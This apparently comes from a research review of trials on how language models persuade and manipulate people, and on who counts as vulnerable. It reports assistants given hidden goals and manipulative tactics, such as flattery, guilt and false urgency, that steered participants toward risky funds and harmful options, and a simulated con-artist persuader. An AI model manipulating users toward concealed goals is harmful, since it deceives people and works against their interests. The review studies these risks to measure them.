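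In the second experiment, four models that were new in late 2025 each argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The intervals overlap widely (about 9 to 29 for Claude and 6 to 18 for Grok), although the order was the same on both issues. These figures count people who came to hold the view the chatbot argued for, so they aren't comparable with the 13.9 pp above, which is an average movement along a scale.

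### Policy, investments and health

Most of the evidence so far concerns politics, but Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on policy, finance and health, in nine trials with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the policy trials, people discussed proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance trials, they divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health trials, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

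About a third of participants read the one-sided information cards described earlier. The rest talked to the model for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to put more money into the risky fund, but the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques with only about half of these participants.

In the trials, a belief counted as flipped if someone who had leaned against the model's or the cards' position crossed the midpoint of the scale. For everyone else, a belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants could also take two actions, one of which cost money. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the trials' counts and odds ratios. The brackets contain the odds ratio relative to the cards and its 95% interval. If the interval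 includes 1, the difference from the cards could be chance.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39; 1.12–1.73) | 56% (1.46; 1.17–1.81) |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83; 1.43–2.35) | 49% (2.10; 1.64–2.69) |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% (1.25; 1.06–1.48) | 40% (1.34; 1.13–1.58) |
| Donated | 12% | 15% (1.25; 0.98–1.58) | 15% (1.25; 0.99–1.58) |
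| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53; 2.71–4.61) | 49% (4.76; 3.65–6.21) |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05; 2.33–3.98) | 65% (3.44; 2.63–4.51) |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16; 0.93–1.45) | 20% (1.20; 0.96–1.49) |
| Invested a bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38; 1.16–1.63) | 62% (1.52; 1.28–1.81) |
| **Health:** belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73; 0.58–0.93) | 59% (1.04; 0.82–1.32) |
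| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79; 0.62–1.02) | 55% (1.42; 1.11–1.82) |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05; 0.85–1.29) | 21% (1.07; 0.87–1.32) |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% (1.02; 0.77–1.36) | 11% (1.16; 0.87–1.53) |

The model's effects were clearest in finance, where nearly twice as many people switched to the fund it favoured after talking to it as after reading the cards. This may be because they could ask the model about technical details.

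Telling the model to manipulate often made no detectable difference to the outcome. In the policy conversations, this instruction more than tripled the share of responses containing a manipulative technique, yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions of the model. Outside policy, the model told to manipulate did significantly better on three of the eight outcomes: strengthening beliefs in finance, strengthening beliefs in health, and flipping beliefs in health.

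These data don't establish that manipulation works on health and fails on politics. The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how often the model used them in the other two subjects. Participants in the health trials also rated the model told to manipulate as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the other version) and more helpful, so the health result may simply reflect a better conversation.

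The counts of techniques are approximate too. The AI judge that produced them agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. People also disagreed with each other, which suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

The health results are also difficult to compare with the others because the cards were so effective there. After reading them, 58% of eligible people strengthened their preference, compared with 17% in finance. With the model told to manipulate, the figures were 59% in health and 49% in finance. The model's odds ratio relative to the cards was therefore only 1.04 in health but 4.76 in finance, even though a larger share of people strengthened their preference in health.

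Neither ranking is reliable. The odds ratios depend on how good the cards were, and the raw percentages include people who would have moved anyway. With a group that received no arguments, the researchers could have estimated the model's full effect on each subject.

### Are people just responding well to evidence?

One objection to treating any of these shifts as a danger is that we usually hope an argument will change people's minds by giving them new facts, about rent control for example. In the 2025 experiments, the fact-based instruction worked best, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. On this view, a larger average effect means that the models have left people better informed.

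*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some support for it. The study compared the influence of chatbots with the results of Deliberative Polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. Many people regard this as a legitimate way to change someone's mind, whichever direction the change takes.

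The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed topics from four earlier Deliberative Polls, covering 65 policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, both for US political issues (p = 0.02) and for rules about AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such pattern in the control group.

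This is encouraging, but the researchers had not told these models to persuade anyone. They instructed only the participants, who were to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. A model that is free to present both sides may well have effects like those of a balanced discussion, so we can learn little from these results about a model instructed to persuade.

The resemblance was also incomplete. Views became less spread out after the Deliberative Polls and slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, although this increase did not differ significantly from the change in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed only after the polls. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes of opinion can come from different processes.

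The accuracy results count against the objection. In the 2025 experiments, changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received the fact-based instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would produce an average effect of 15.9 percentage points, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions tested.

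False claims were probably a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Across the 2025 experiments, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive than models that made the same number of claims but fewer false ones.

If people were weighing the evidence well, accurate claims should have moved them more than inaccurate ones. But in the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen conditions are too few to make much of that gap, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if accuracy made the claims persuasive. Participants also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.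 They appear to have responded to what looked like evidence. That is reasonable in a 14-minute conversation with no time to check anything, but it is also easy to exploit.

Accurate facts can also mislead if someone selects them to support one side. In the finance trials by Akbulut and colleagues, the model was given the goal of promoting the steady fund to some participants and the risky one to others. Participants tended to move towards the fund it promoted. The facts about the two funds were the same in both cases, so the difference in participants' conclusions came from the goal. The model hid this goal from participants, who might have discounted its advice if they had known.

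This does not establish that the average participant was harmed. Manipulation may wrong people just by bypassing their judgement, but Akbulut and colleagues could not measure whether it left anyone worse off, partly because causing such harm would be unethical. The funds were imaginary, and there was no right choice between them. Political questions often have no agreed right answer either. The quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, described earlier, is more informative here because its questions had correct answers. The AI did lead people to wrong ones, though each participant lost little as a result.

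Harm to society could be large even if each person's change of opinion is trivial. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues worry that persuasive AI will benefit whoever can afford the best models, or the companies that decide which positions those models argue for. They also say that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. The effect depends largely on what the AI replaces, because human political advocacy is often selective or misleading, and a chatbot that gets 80% of its facts right might be an improvement on some of it.

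I think the objection is partly right, because an average effect of 14 points measures a capability and is not in itself a measure of harm. The trials show that models can persuade about as well with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones and, at least in the finance trials, for either side of a choice. Whether this capability does harm depends on who uses it and for what, which an efficacy test does not measure.

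### From opinions to costly actions

Getting people to give something up is harder than changing their ratings, and the strongest evidence that models can do it comes from the fourth experiment in the 2026 study. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

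Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence (interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The AI's lead of 14.7 pence came partly from persuading more people to give and partly from getting larger donations from those who did. The canvassers worked by text and may do better in person.

In the trials by Akbulut and colleagues, the results were weaker when the outcome involved money. In the policy trials, the model flipped many more beliefs than the cards did, but its effect on donations could have been due to chance. In the health trials, it had no clear effect on whether people paid for a supplement. In the finance trials, however, people who had talked to the model were more willing to invest a bonus.

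These results may differ because the models were given different tasks. Claude asked for the donation itself, and the researchers had told it to explain what each gift would accomplish. Gemini argued about a policy, and participants got the chance to donate to a related organisation afterwards. A person can agree with a chatbot about facial recognition and still see no reason to give money to a campaign. In the petition study described earlier, the versions of AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. To find out whether a model can get people to take an action, researchers therefore have to test it on that action, with instructions suited to it.

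The stakes in all these trials were low, because participants were giving away money they had only just received, and never more than a few pounds. Getting someone to give 21 pence of a £1 bonus doesn't show that a model could get them to change their pension fund. The donation effect also didn't last, although that matters little to a fraudster, who needs someone to pay only once. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers on how much participants donated.

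### From paid trials to ordinary use

Participants in these trials had agreed to take part and were paid. In ordinary life, people can leave the conversation when a chatbot starts arguing about immigration. Hackenburg and colleagues see this difference as perhaps the most important limit on their 2025 results, because the long, detailed conversations that changed opinions most may also be the hardest to get people to have.

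If a campaign's chatbot raised agreement by 14 points among people who talked to it, but only two voters in a hundred were willing to do so, average agreement among all voters would rise by roughly 0.28 points (0.02 × 14). If the effect on those who talked to it then faded to 1.9 points, as it did over several months in the 2026 study, the average rise would be about 0.04 points. Opponents would presumably have chatbots too, but in most of these trials participants heard from only one persuader and no opponent.

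Other differences could make ordinary influence larger. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, so no campaign has to persuade them to start. They can also return to the same subject many times. No trial described here tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, or whether later conversations only restore what faded after the first. If the effects do add up, a trial with a single paid session underestimates the influence of a chatbot that someone uses every day.

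The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues is closer to ordinary use than the others because the researchers did not tell the models to persuade, though they still paid the participants and chose the topic for them. About 44% of the people who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for political issues and 1.30 for AI policy. These figures count movement in either direction and include the small changes people make whenever they answer a question twice, so they can't be compared with the 9 to 14 points from the persuasion trials. The researchers describe the shifts as modest compared with those from models told to persuade.

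## Who counts as vulnerable, and are vulnerable people moved more?

None of the large trials described so far recruited a vulnerable group and compared it with everyone else, so we can't tell from them whether language models persuade vulnerable people more easily. Some people in these trials did respond differently from others, but whether those differences are related to vulnerability depends on how we define it.

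### Traits, situations and relationships

The simplest definition of vulnerability uses fixed or slowly changing traits, such as old age or an intellectual disability. Researchers can record these easily, and people rarely change groups during a study. But a trait can be a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular person is. A retired accountant of 75 may be harder to talk into a bad investment than her 30-year-old grandson, yet a definition based on age would count only her as vulnerable.

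Vulnerability can also come and go with a person's situation. Grief, debt and acute illness can make a careful person more willing to accept anything that promises relief, or leave them too tired to check it. An accountant may be much easier to mislead in the months after her husband's death than she was before it, and a questionnaire about her age and education would not detect the change.

Other people are vulnerable because of a relationship. Someone who talks every evening to a companion chatbot (one designed to act as a friend or partner) may accept suggestions from it that she would reject from a stranger. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could exploit this. Its chatbot might steer users towards a paid subscription, or encourage them to withdraw from other people, under the guise of relieving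 stress, so that they come to depend on it.

A single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot cannot test for this kind of vulnerability. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the persuaders in their 2026 study were all strangers to the participants, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. They have human persuaders in mind, since a friend or a family doctor might do better than a hired canvasser. The same may be true of a chatbot that someone has confided in for months.

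On a layered account, these three definitions are compatible. Everyone is vulnerable to some extent, because everyone gets tired, has to trust somebody and lacks the knowledge to check most of what they hear. Particular traits, situations and relationships add further layers of vulnerability. The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed this approach as an alternative to labelling whole groups as vulnerable. A label suggests something permanent about a person, but people can gain or lose layers as their circumstances change.

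Age alone may add very little to the accountant's vulnerability. Bereavement adds a layer, and so does having a chatbot as her main company. These layers may also make each other worse. Grief might not lead to a bad investment if her friends look over her plans, but it could if her only adviser is a chatbot that earns a commission.

The layered account describes real people better than a list of groups does, but it is harder to test. Researchers can test a single label, such as old age, by comparing people over 70 with people under 70. Five layers, each present or absent, give 32 possible combinations, and the most worrying ones, such as being old, bereaved, indebted and isolated, will be rare in any ordinary sample. The account is also hard to refute, because if a trial finds that older people are no easier to persuade, a defender can always reply that the participants lacked some other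 layer.

### Easier to move, or worse harmed?

We often call people vulnerable without saying whether they are easier to move or whether the same movement would harm them more. The difference is clearer if we write expected harm as a product:

*expected harm = probability of being moved × loss if moved*

Suppose a chatbot persuades 10% of its users, rich and poor alike, to put £2,000 into a worthless scheme. Someone with savings of £100,000 would lose 2% of them, while someone with £2,500 would lose 80%. The expected loss is therefore 0.2% of savings for the first person (0.10 × 2%) and 8% for the second (0.10 × 80%), which is forty times as much. A persuasion trial that compared rich and poor participants would find no difference in how easily they were persuaded.

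A person can also be easily persuaded without suffering much harm. Someone who has never thought about rules for space exploration may move 30 points after reading one argument and lose nothing, or even benefit if the argument was sound.

It also matters whether persuasion leads people to better or worse decisions. Someone who does whatever a chatbot advises will make better decisions than a stubborn person would if the chatbot is honest and knows more than he does, but worse ones if it is dishonest. He is equally ready to follow advice in both cases, but only the second gives us a reason to protect him. A trial that measures how far people move towards whatever position the researchers assigned cannot distinguish a useful openness to information from a harmful one.

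Akbulut and colleagues similarly say that whether manipulation leads to a harmful outcome depends on whether it changes a person's belief or behaviour and whether that change goes against the person's interests. A subgroup effect on a rating scale is evidence only about the change. To learn about the harm, researchers would also need to know about each person's circumstances, such as how large a loss they could bear.

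### Subgroups in the 2026 study

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) decided in advance to divide participants by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 groups. AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders by a statistically significant margin in 45 of these groups, with leads of 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points. In the other four, the lead was not statistically significant, though AI may still have been more persuasive.

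It would be easy to conclude from this that AI persuades all sorts of people about equally well. But the figures are AI's lead over human persuaders in the same group, and not the effect of AI compared with no persuasion. An invented example shows how much this matters:

| Group | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 20 pp | 14 pp | 6 pp |
| Under 70 | 11 pp | 5 pp | 6 pp |

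Here older people are moved more than younger ones, nearly twice as far by AI and nearly three times as far by human persuaders. An analysis of AI's lead over the human persuaders would still find that age made no difference, because the lead is about the same in both age groups. Such an analysis can also find a difference between two groups that AI moves equally, if the human persuaders do worse with one of them.

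The researchers also tested whether each of the 14 characteristics changed the size of the lead. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>) that at least one would come out significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/14 (about 0.0036), the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. Every result up to the last one at or below its threshold counts as significant.

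AI's lead still varied with two characteristics, the participant's opinion before the conversation and their knowledge of the issue. The lead was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement (a quarter of participants agreed less) and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more.

We would not normally call opposing a policy or knowing little about an issue a vulnerability. A ceiling effect may account for part of the result for opponents. People who know less about an issue may be less able to recognise a bad argument, but they also have more to learn, and the AI gave them far more information than the human persuaders did. Either could explain the AI's wider lead among them, and we cannot tell from this comparison which is right.

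The other 12 characteristics made no clear difference to AI's lead over humans. This is weak evidence about vulnerability, because the lead stays the same if a characteristic makes people equally easier for humans and AI to persuade. For example, if loneliness made people more receptive to anyone who paid attention to them, that effect could be entirely absent from the lead.

A separate analysis of participants who initially opposed the stance gives a better idea of how many people changed sides. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported the stance, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The 48% does not isolate the AI's effect, because it does not come from a comparison with a control group. The larger effect on initial opponents in the 2025 experiments does come from such a comparison, but neither result measures the effect on people who are ill,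 isolated or in debt.

### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. More than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference, but in the policy trials, for example, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate.

These are differences in how often people in each country strengthened or changed a belief or took an action. They don't isolate the chatbot's effect, because the researchers pooled everyone in a country, including the third or so who had only read information cards. Suppose that in one country 30% of the people who read the cards sign a petition, along with 40% of those who talk to the chatbot, and that in another country the figures are 50% and 60%. The chatbot adds 10 percentage points in both. But if a third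 of participants in each country read the cards, the pooled rates are 36.7% and 56.7%, and a large trial will find a highly significant difference between the countries.

Such a difference could arise because people in one country are more willing to sign petitions, or because they use a 0–100 scale differently. It could also come from the materials, since the researchers sensibly adapted the policy trials to each country. Some Indian participants, for example, discussed replacing farm subsidies with a cash payment, which is not currently debated in Britain. The bonuses also differed. In the policy trials, participants could donate from a bonus of £3 in the UK or ₹180 in India. In the finance trials, they could invest a bonus of £1 in the UK or ₹180 in India. Relative to the British bonus, the Indian bonus was therefore three times as large in the finance trials as in the policy trials.

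Even if the chatbot did affect people in India differently, that would not show that they were more vulnerable. On policy and health, Indian participants took actions more often but strengthened their beliefs less often, so the answer would depend on which outcome we chose. It would also depend on whether the actions were bad for them, and signing a petition usually isn't. The researchers conclude only that results from one region may not hold in another, and the data support that.

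### A trial with manipulative assistants

Most persuasion trials have no right answer, so researchers can't say that a participant chose badly. Sabour and colleagues used choices that had better and worse answers. They recruited 233 adults through Prolific and the Chinese social media platform WeChat, and asked each to play a user with a given problem. In the financial half, participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a website for buying clothes. In the emotional half, they decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

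Each problem came with four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases were a probable scam, a product over the user's budget and one with a low initial price but recurring fees. The harmful ways of coping were avoiding the problem, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, messaged an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

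The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three assistants, all of which ran on GPT-4o and received the participant's personality scores. The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

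The table shows the percentage of decisions in which people's preferred option changed for the worse or for the better. In the rest, they kept their original preference.

| Change in preferred option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial:** for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| For the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| **Emotional:** for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
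| For the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal made a large difference in both halves of the trial. The phrase "for the worse" slightly exaggerates the damage, because the researchers also counted people who switched from one harmful option to another. Adding a list of tactics to the hidden goal had almost no further effect, and Akbulut and colleagues found much the same on public policy. Few people seem to have realised what was happening. In the financial half, 86.8% of those who talked to the assistant with the hidden goal but no list of tactics described it afterwards as helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

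Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation in financial decisions than in emotional ones. Across all three assistants, preferences changed for the worse in 49.4% of financial decisions and 32.2% of emotional ones. But this comparison has the same flaw as the one between countries, because preferences changed for the worse more often in financial decisions even with the neutral assistant.

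The hidden goal added 33.1 percentage points to the neutral assistant's rate for financial decisions and 29.5 for emotional ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, and when the effects are expressed as odds ratios, the emotional one is larger, at about 5.0 compared with 4.0 for financial decisions. The trial therefore gives good evidence that hidden goals can lead people to worse choices, but very little evidence that people are more easily swayed in one kind of decision than the other.

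Vulnerable people often bring problems like those in the emotional half of the study to chatbots, but the researchers excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, a reasonable precaution because taking part might have distressed them. Participants were therefore imagining someone else's low self-esteem and could forget about it afterwards. The results show that generally healthy adults can be led to rate self-blame more highly as a way of coping. We don't know how a person with depression would respond to the same assistant, or how it might harm them.

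### Do susceptibility scales predict who is moved?

If a questionnaire could identify easily manipulated people in advance, researchers could estimate who was at risk without exposing anyone to a manipulative chatbot. Companies could also use it to add protections for the users who needed them.

Sabour and colleagues gave participants several such questionnaires before the conversations. These covered personality, self-esteem, social support, attitudes to AI and susceptibility to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. The last measures traits such as obedience, trust and normative commitment, which is roughly a person's sense of obligation to return favours and follow social norms.

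The researchers scored each decision as −1 if the preferred option changed for the worse, 1 if it changed for the better and 0 if it did not change. They then estimated how the score varied with the type of assistant and with each trait. In financial decisions, people with lower self-esteem had worse scores (p = 0.03). A ten-point difference in self-esteem was associated with a difference of about 0.2 in the score, compared with 0.59 for talking to the assistant with a hidden goal instead of the neutral one. In emotional decisions, people with higher normative commitment had better scores (p = 0.008).

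Chance alone could explain these results. The analysis estimated 27 coefficients for personal characteristics and other background factors in each half of the trial, or 54 altogether. If none of these factors mattered, we would expect two or three coefficients to have p-values below 0.05, and two did. Neither would remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that Hackenburg and colleagues applied to their own moderators. With 27 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0019 to pass on its own.

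People with more normative commitment, a sense of obligation, did better in this trial. This result is also awkward, because con artists can exploit a sense of obligation, which is presumably why a questionnaire about social engineering measures it. The other five traits on that questionnaire had no significant relation to the score in either half.

The evidence is weaker for some groups we might expect to be vulnerable. The researchers report that unemployed people tended to make worse financial decisions, but the result was not significant (p = 0.08), and only 14 of the 116 people in the financial half were in that employment category. Social support, the trial's closest measure to loneliness, had no clear relation to the score. Age had no clear relation to it either, but the average participant was about 31, so the trial provides little evidence about older people.

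There is a more basic problem with the analysis. To show that manipulation works better on people with a certain trait, researchers need a model with an extra term:

*score = a + b × manipulation + c × trait + d × (manipulation × trait)*

Here *manipulation* is 1 for a manipulative assistant and 0 for the neutral one. The coefficient *b* is the effect of manipulation on someone who scores zero on the trait, and *c* is how much people with more of the trait differ when the assistant is neutral. The interaction coefficient, *d*, measures susceptibility to manipulation, because it shows whether manipulation affects people with more of the trait differently. Sabour and colleagues did not include it. Their result for self-esteem could therefore mean that any assistant, even one trying to help, can easily talk less confident people out of a good choice. In that case, they would not be especially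 easy to manipulate.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants about their trust in AI, but only after the experiment. Being persuaded by the chatbot may have made some participants trust AI more, so if trust and persuasion were related, it would be hard to tell which had led to the other.

People's judgement of their own vulnerability is probably not a good substitute for a questionnaire. In a study reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), attackers had secretly tampered with participants' AI assistants. Although 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, only 8.6% noticed anything wrong when given only a basic warning.

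Even if someone developed a scale that passed all these tests, it might still be bad at picking out individuals. Suppose 20 people in every 100 score as susceptible, and a chatbot changes the minds of 30% of them but only 15% of everyone else. The susceptible group is twice as easy to persuade, but the chatbot has changed the minds of six people in that group (20 × 0.30) and twelve outside it (80 × 0.15). A company that protected only the susceptible group would therefore miss two thirds of the people the chatbot persuaded.

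### The people these trials leave out

None of the studies by Hackenburg, Akbulut and Sabour and their colleagues set out to recruit older people, adolescents, lonely people or people with a mental illness to compare them with others. Hackenburg and colleagues admitted only adults, and Sabour and colleagues' trial of manipulative assistants excluded minors and people who were ill. Akbulut and colleagues leave the question of how vulnerable populations might be exploited to future research, and name mental health, companionship and romance as further settings that may need testing. Users are most likely to depend on the chatbot in those settings.

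To show that members of a vulnerable group are easier to persuade, a study has to compare them with other people. Suppose researchers send an AI-written phishing email (a fraudulent message that imitates a trustworthy sender) to pensioners who have agreed to take part in a study of online safety, and 12% click on the link. A bank would want to know that figure, but it does not show that age makes people easier to deceive. To test that, the researchers would have to send the same email to younger people. To find out whether AI had made matters worse, they would also have to send both groups an email written by a human fraudster.

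If 12% of the younger people clicked too, the pensioners would be no easier to fool. The pensioners might still need protection most, because a 75-year-old who loses her savings has much less time to earn them back.

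## How can harm to vulnerable people be estimated without exposing them to it?

No responsible ethics committee would approve a study that let a chatbot manipulate depressed people and others to compare the resulting harm, although this would be the most direct way to learn whether depressed people are harmed more. Akbulut and colleagues instead looked for small, apparent losses, such as the loss of part of a bonus, that might indicate a risk of larger ones.

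Researchers also tend to exclude the people they most want to learn about, as Sabour and colleagues did with anyone who was ill. This protects those people during the experiment, but they keep using chatbots afterwards, and nobody has learned how the chatbots affect them. Including them raises the problem of consent. A person having a psychotic episode may be unable to weigh the risks of taking part, and someone who depends on a companion chatbot may agree to anything that lets her keep talking to it.

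Researchers can have a second model play a vulnerable person, study records of past conversations, or check whether a model behaves differently towards users who seem vulnerable.

### Simulated persuadees

In a simulated trial, one model tries to persuade another, which plays the persuadee. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) automated this procedure for multi-turn conversations, and *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted it. In the adapted version, the persuadee first rates its support for a claim on a five-point scale. The two models then exchange seven messages, starting with the persuader, and the persuadee rates the claim again. The persuader's score is the change in rating divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, because the rating could have risen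 by at most 3 points.

Researchers can make the persuadee vulnerable by adding a persona, which is an instruction to answer as a person with particular traits. The persona might be a 74-year-old widow who lives alone and has begun to rely on a chatbot for company. Because the widow is simulated, researchers can run thousands of these conversations and even let the persuader try to defraud her. In one of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, the persuader plays a con artist trying to get money from a persuadee who holds an imaginary $100. In another, the persuadee resists a harmless request while playing one of five personalities, such as an anxious or conflict-averse one.

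These tests show how one model responds to another. The results can serve as an estimate for real widows only if the model gives in about as often as they would. Bozdag and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI's GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, so the same simulated widow would probably be harder to fool when played by one model than by the other.

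The persona's description can also determine the test's result. A model told to play a gullible character will probably behave gullibly, but this shows only that it followed the instruction. If the description says only that the character is old and bereaved, the model has to infer how such a person behaves and may rely on stereotypes about old people.

The choice of persona may even change which persuader looks most dangerous. In one of the nine tests, models try to persuade two simulated personas, one easy to persuade and one hard, to eat less meat. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked fifteen models with each persona and found a correlation of −0.30 between the two rankings, so models that ranked high with one persona tended to rank somewhat lower with the other. With so few models, the true correlation could well be zero or slightly positive, but the result still gives no support for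 applying a ranking from one kind of person to another.

According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, earlier work found that simulated people agreed strongly with human judgements on tests that score written arguments, but that agreement was mixed on tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour. Estimating harm requires the second kind of test. Bozdag and colleagues say that human evaluations and earlier studies support their framework. But a simulation could correctly identify which models are persuasive in general and still mispredict how lonely people respond to them.

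In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) compared personas with people from the same groups. They told three models to answer as someone rural, urban, female, male, young or old. The models judged whether claims from social media were true after reading arguments that people had written for and against them. The researchers also recruited people from the six groups, who judged claims after reading arguments written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

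The data hardly support the researchers' conclusion that the simulations mirror human trends. On individual claims, the correlation between the models' judgements and people's was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.12 for Llama 3 70B and 0.03 for Qwen 2.5 72B. In each group, only two people read the arguments and two more served as controls, so one unusually credulous participant could produce a difference between old and young. The paper is also inconsistent about age, reporting in one place that younger participants judged more accurately and in another that older ones did.

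Persuasion also had opposite effects on people and models. People who read arguments were less accurate than the control group, while models given arguments were more accurate than without them. The people and models read different arguments, which may explain the discrepancy. To find out whether a persona responds like a person, researchers would have to show both the same text.

Simulation can also change how the persuading model behaves. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones. A simulated trial may therefore overestimate how much manipulation a vulnerable person would face.

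Simulated trials are more reliable for testing what a model refuses to do, because a refusal to play a con artist is informative even if the victim is unrealistic. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every time. But a model can get a low persuasion score because it often doesn't argue as asked, even if it is very persuasive when it does. When Dementaviciute and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to argue for false claims, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the simulated persuadee 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

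### Records of real use

AI companies hold records of conversations with vulnerable people, so researchers can study these without exposing anyone to anything new. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis or of emotional dependence on the chatbot. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the estimates for crises, and *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* also gives the one for emotional dependence.

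In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed clearly irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. One scale measured the user's vulnerability, and another the potential for "reality distortion", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. A conversation in which Claude confirmed a delusion might be rated severe. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted.

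| Sign in the records | Company | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 0.07% | users active in a week |
| | | 0.01% | messages |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | 0.15% | users active in a week |
| | | 0.05% | messages |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0.15% | users active in a week |
| Severe vulnerability | Anthropic | about 0.3% | conversations |
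| Severe potential for reality distortion | Anthropic | 0.076% | conversations |
| User had adopted a distorted belief | Anthropic | 0.048% | conversations |
| User had taken an action at odds with their own values | Anthropic | 0.018% | conversations |

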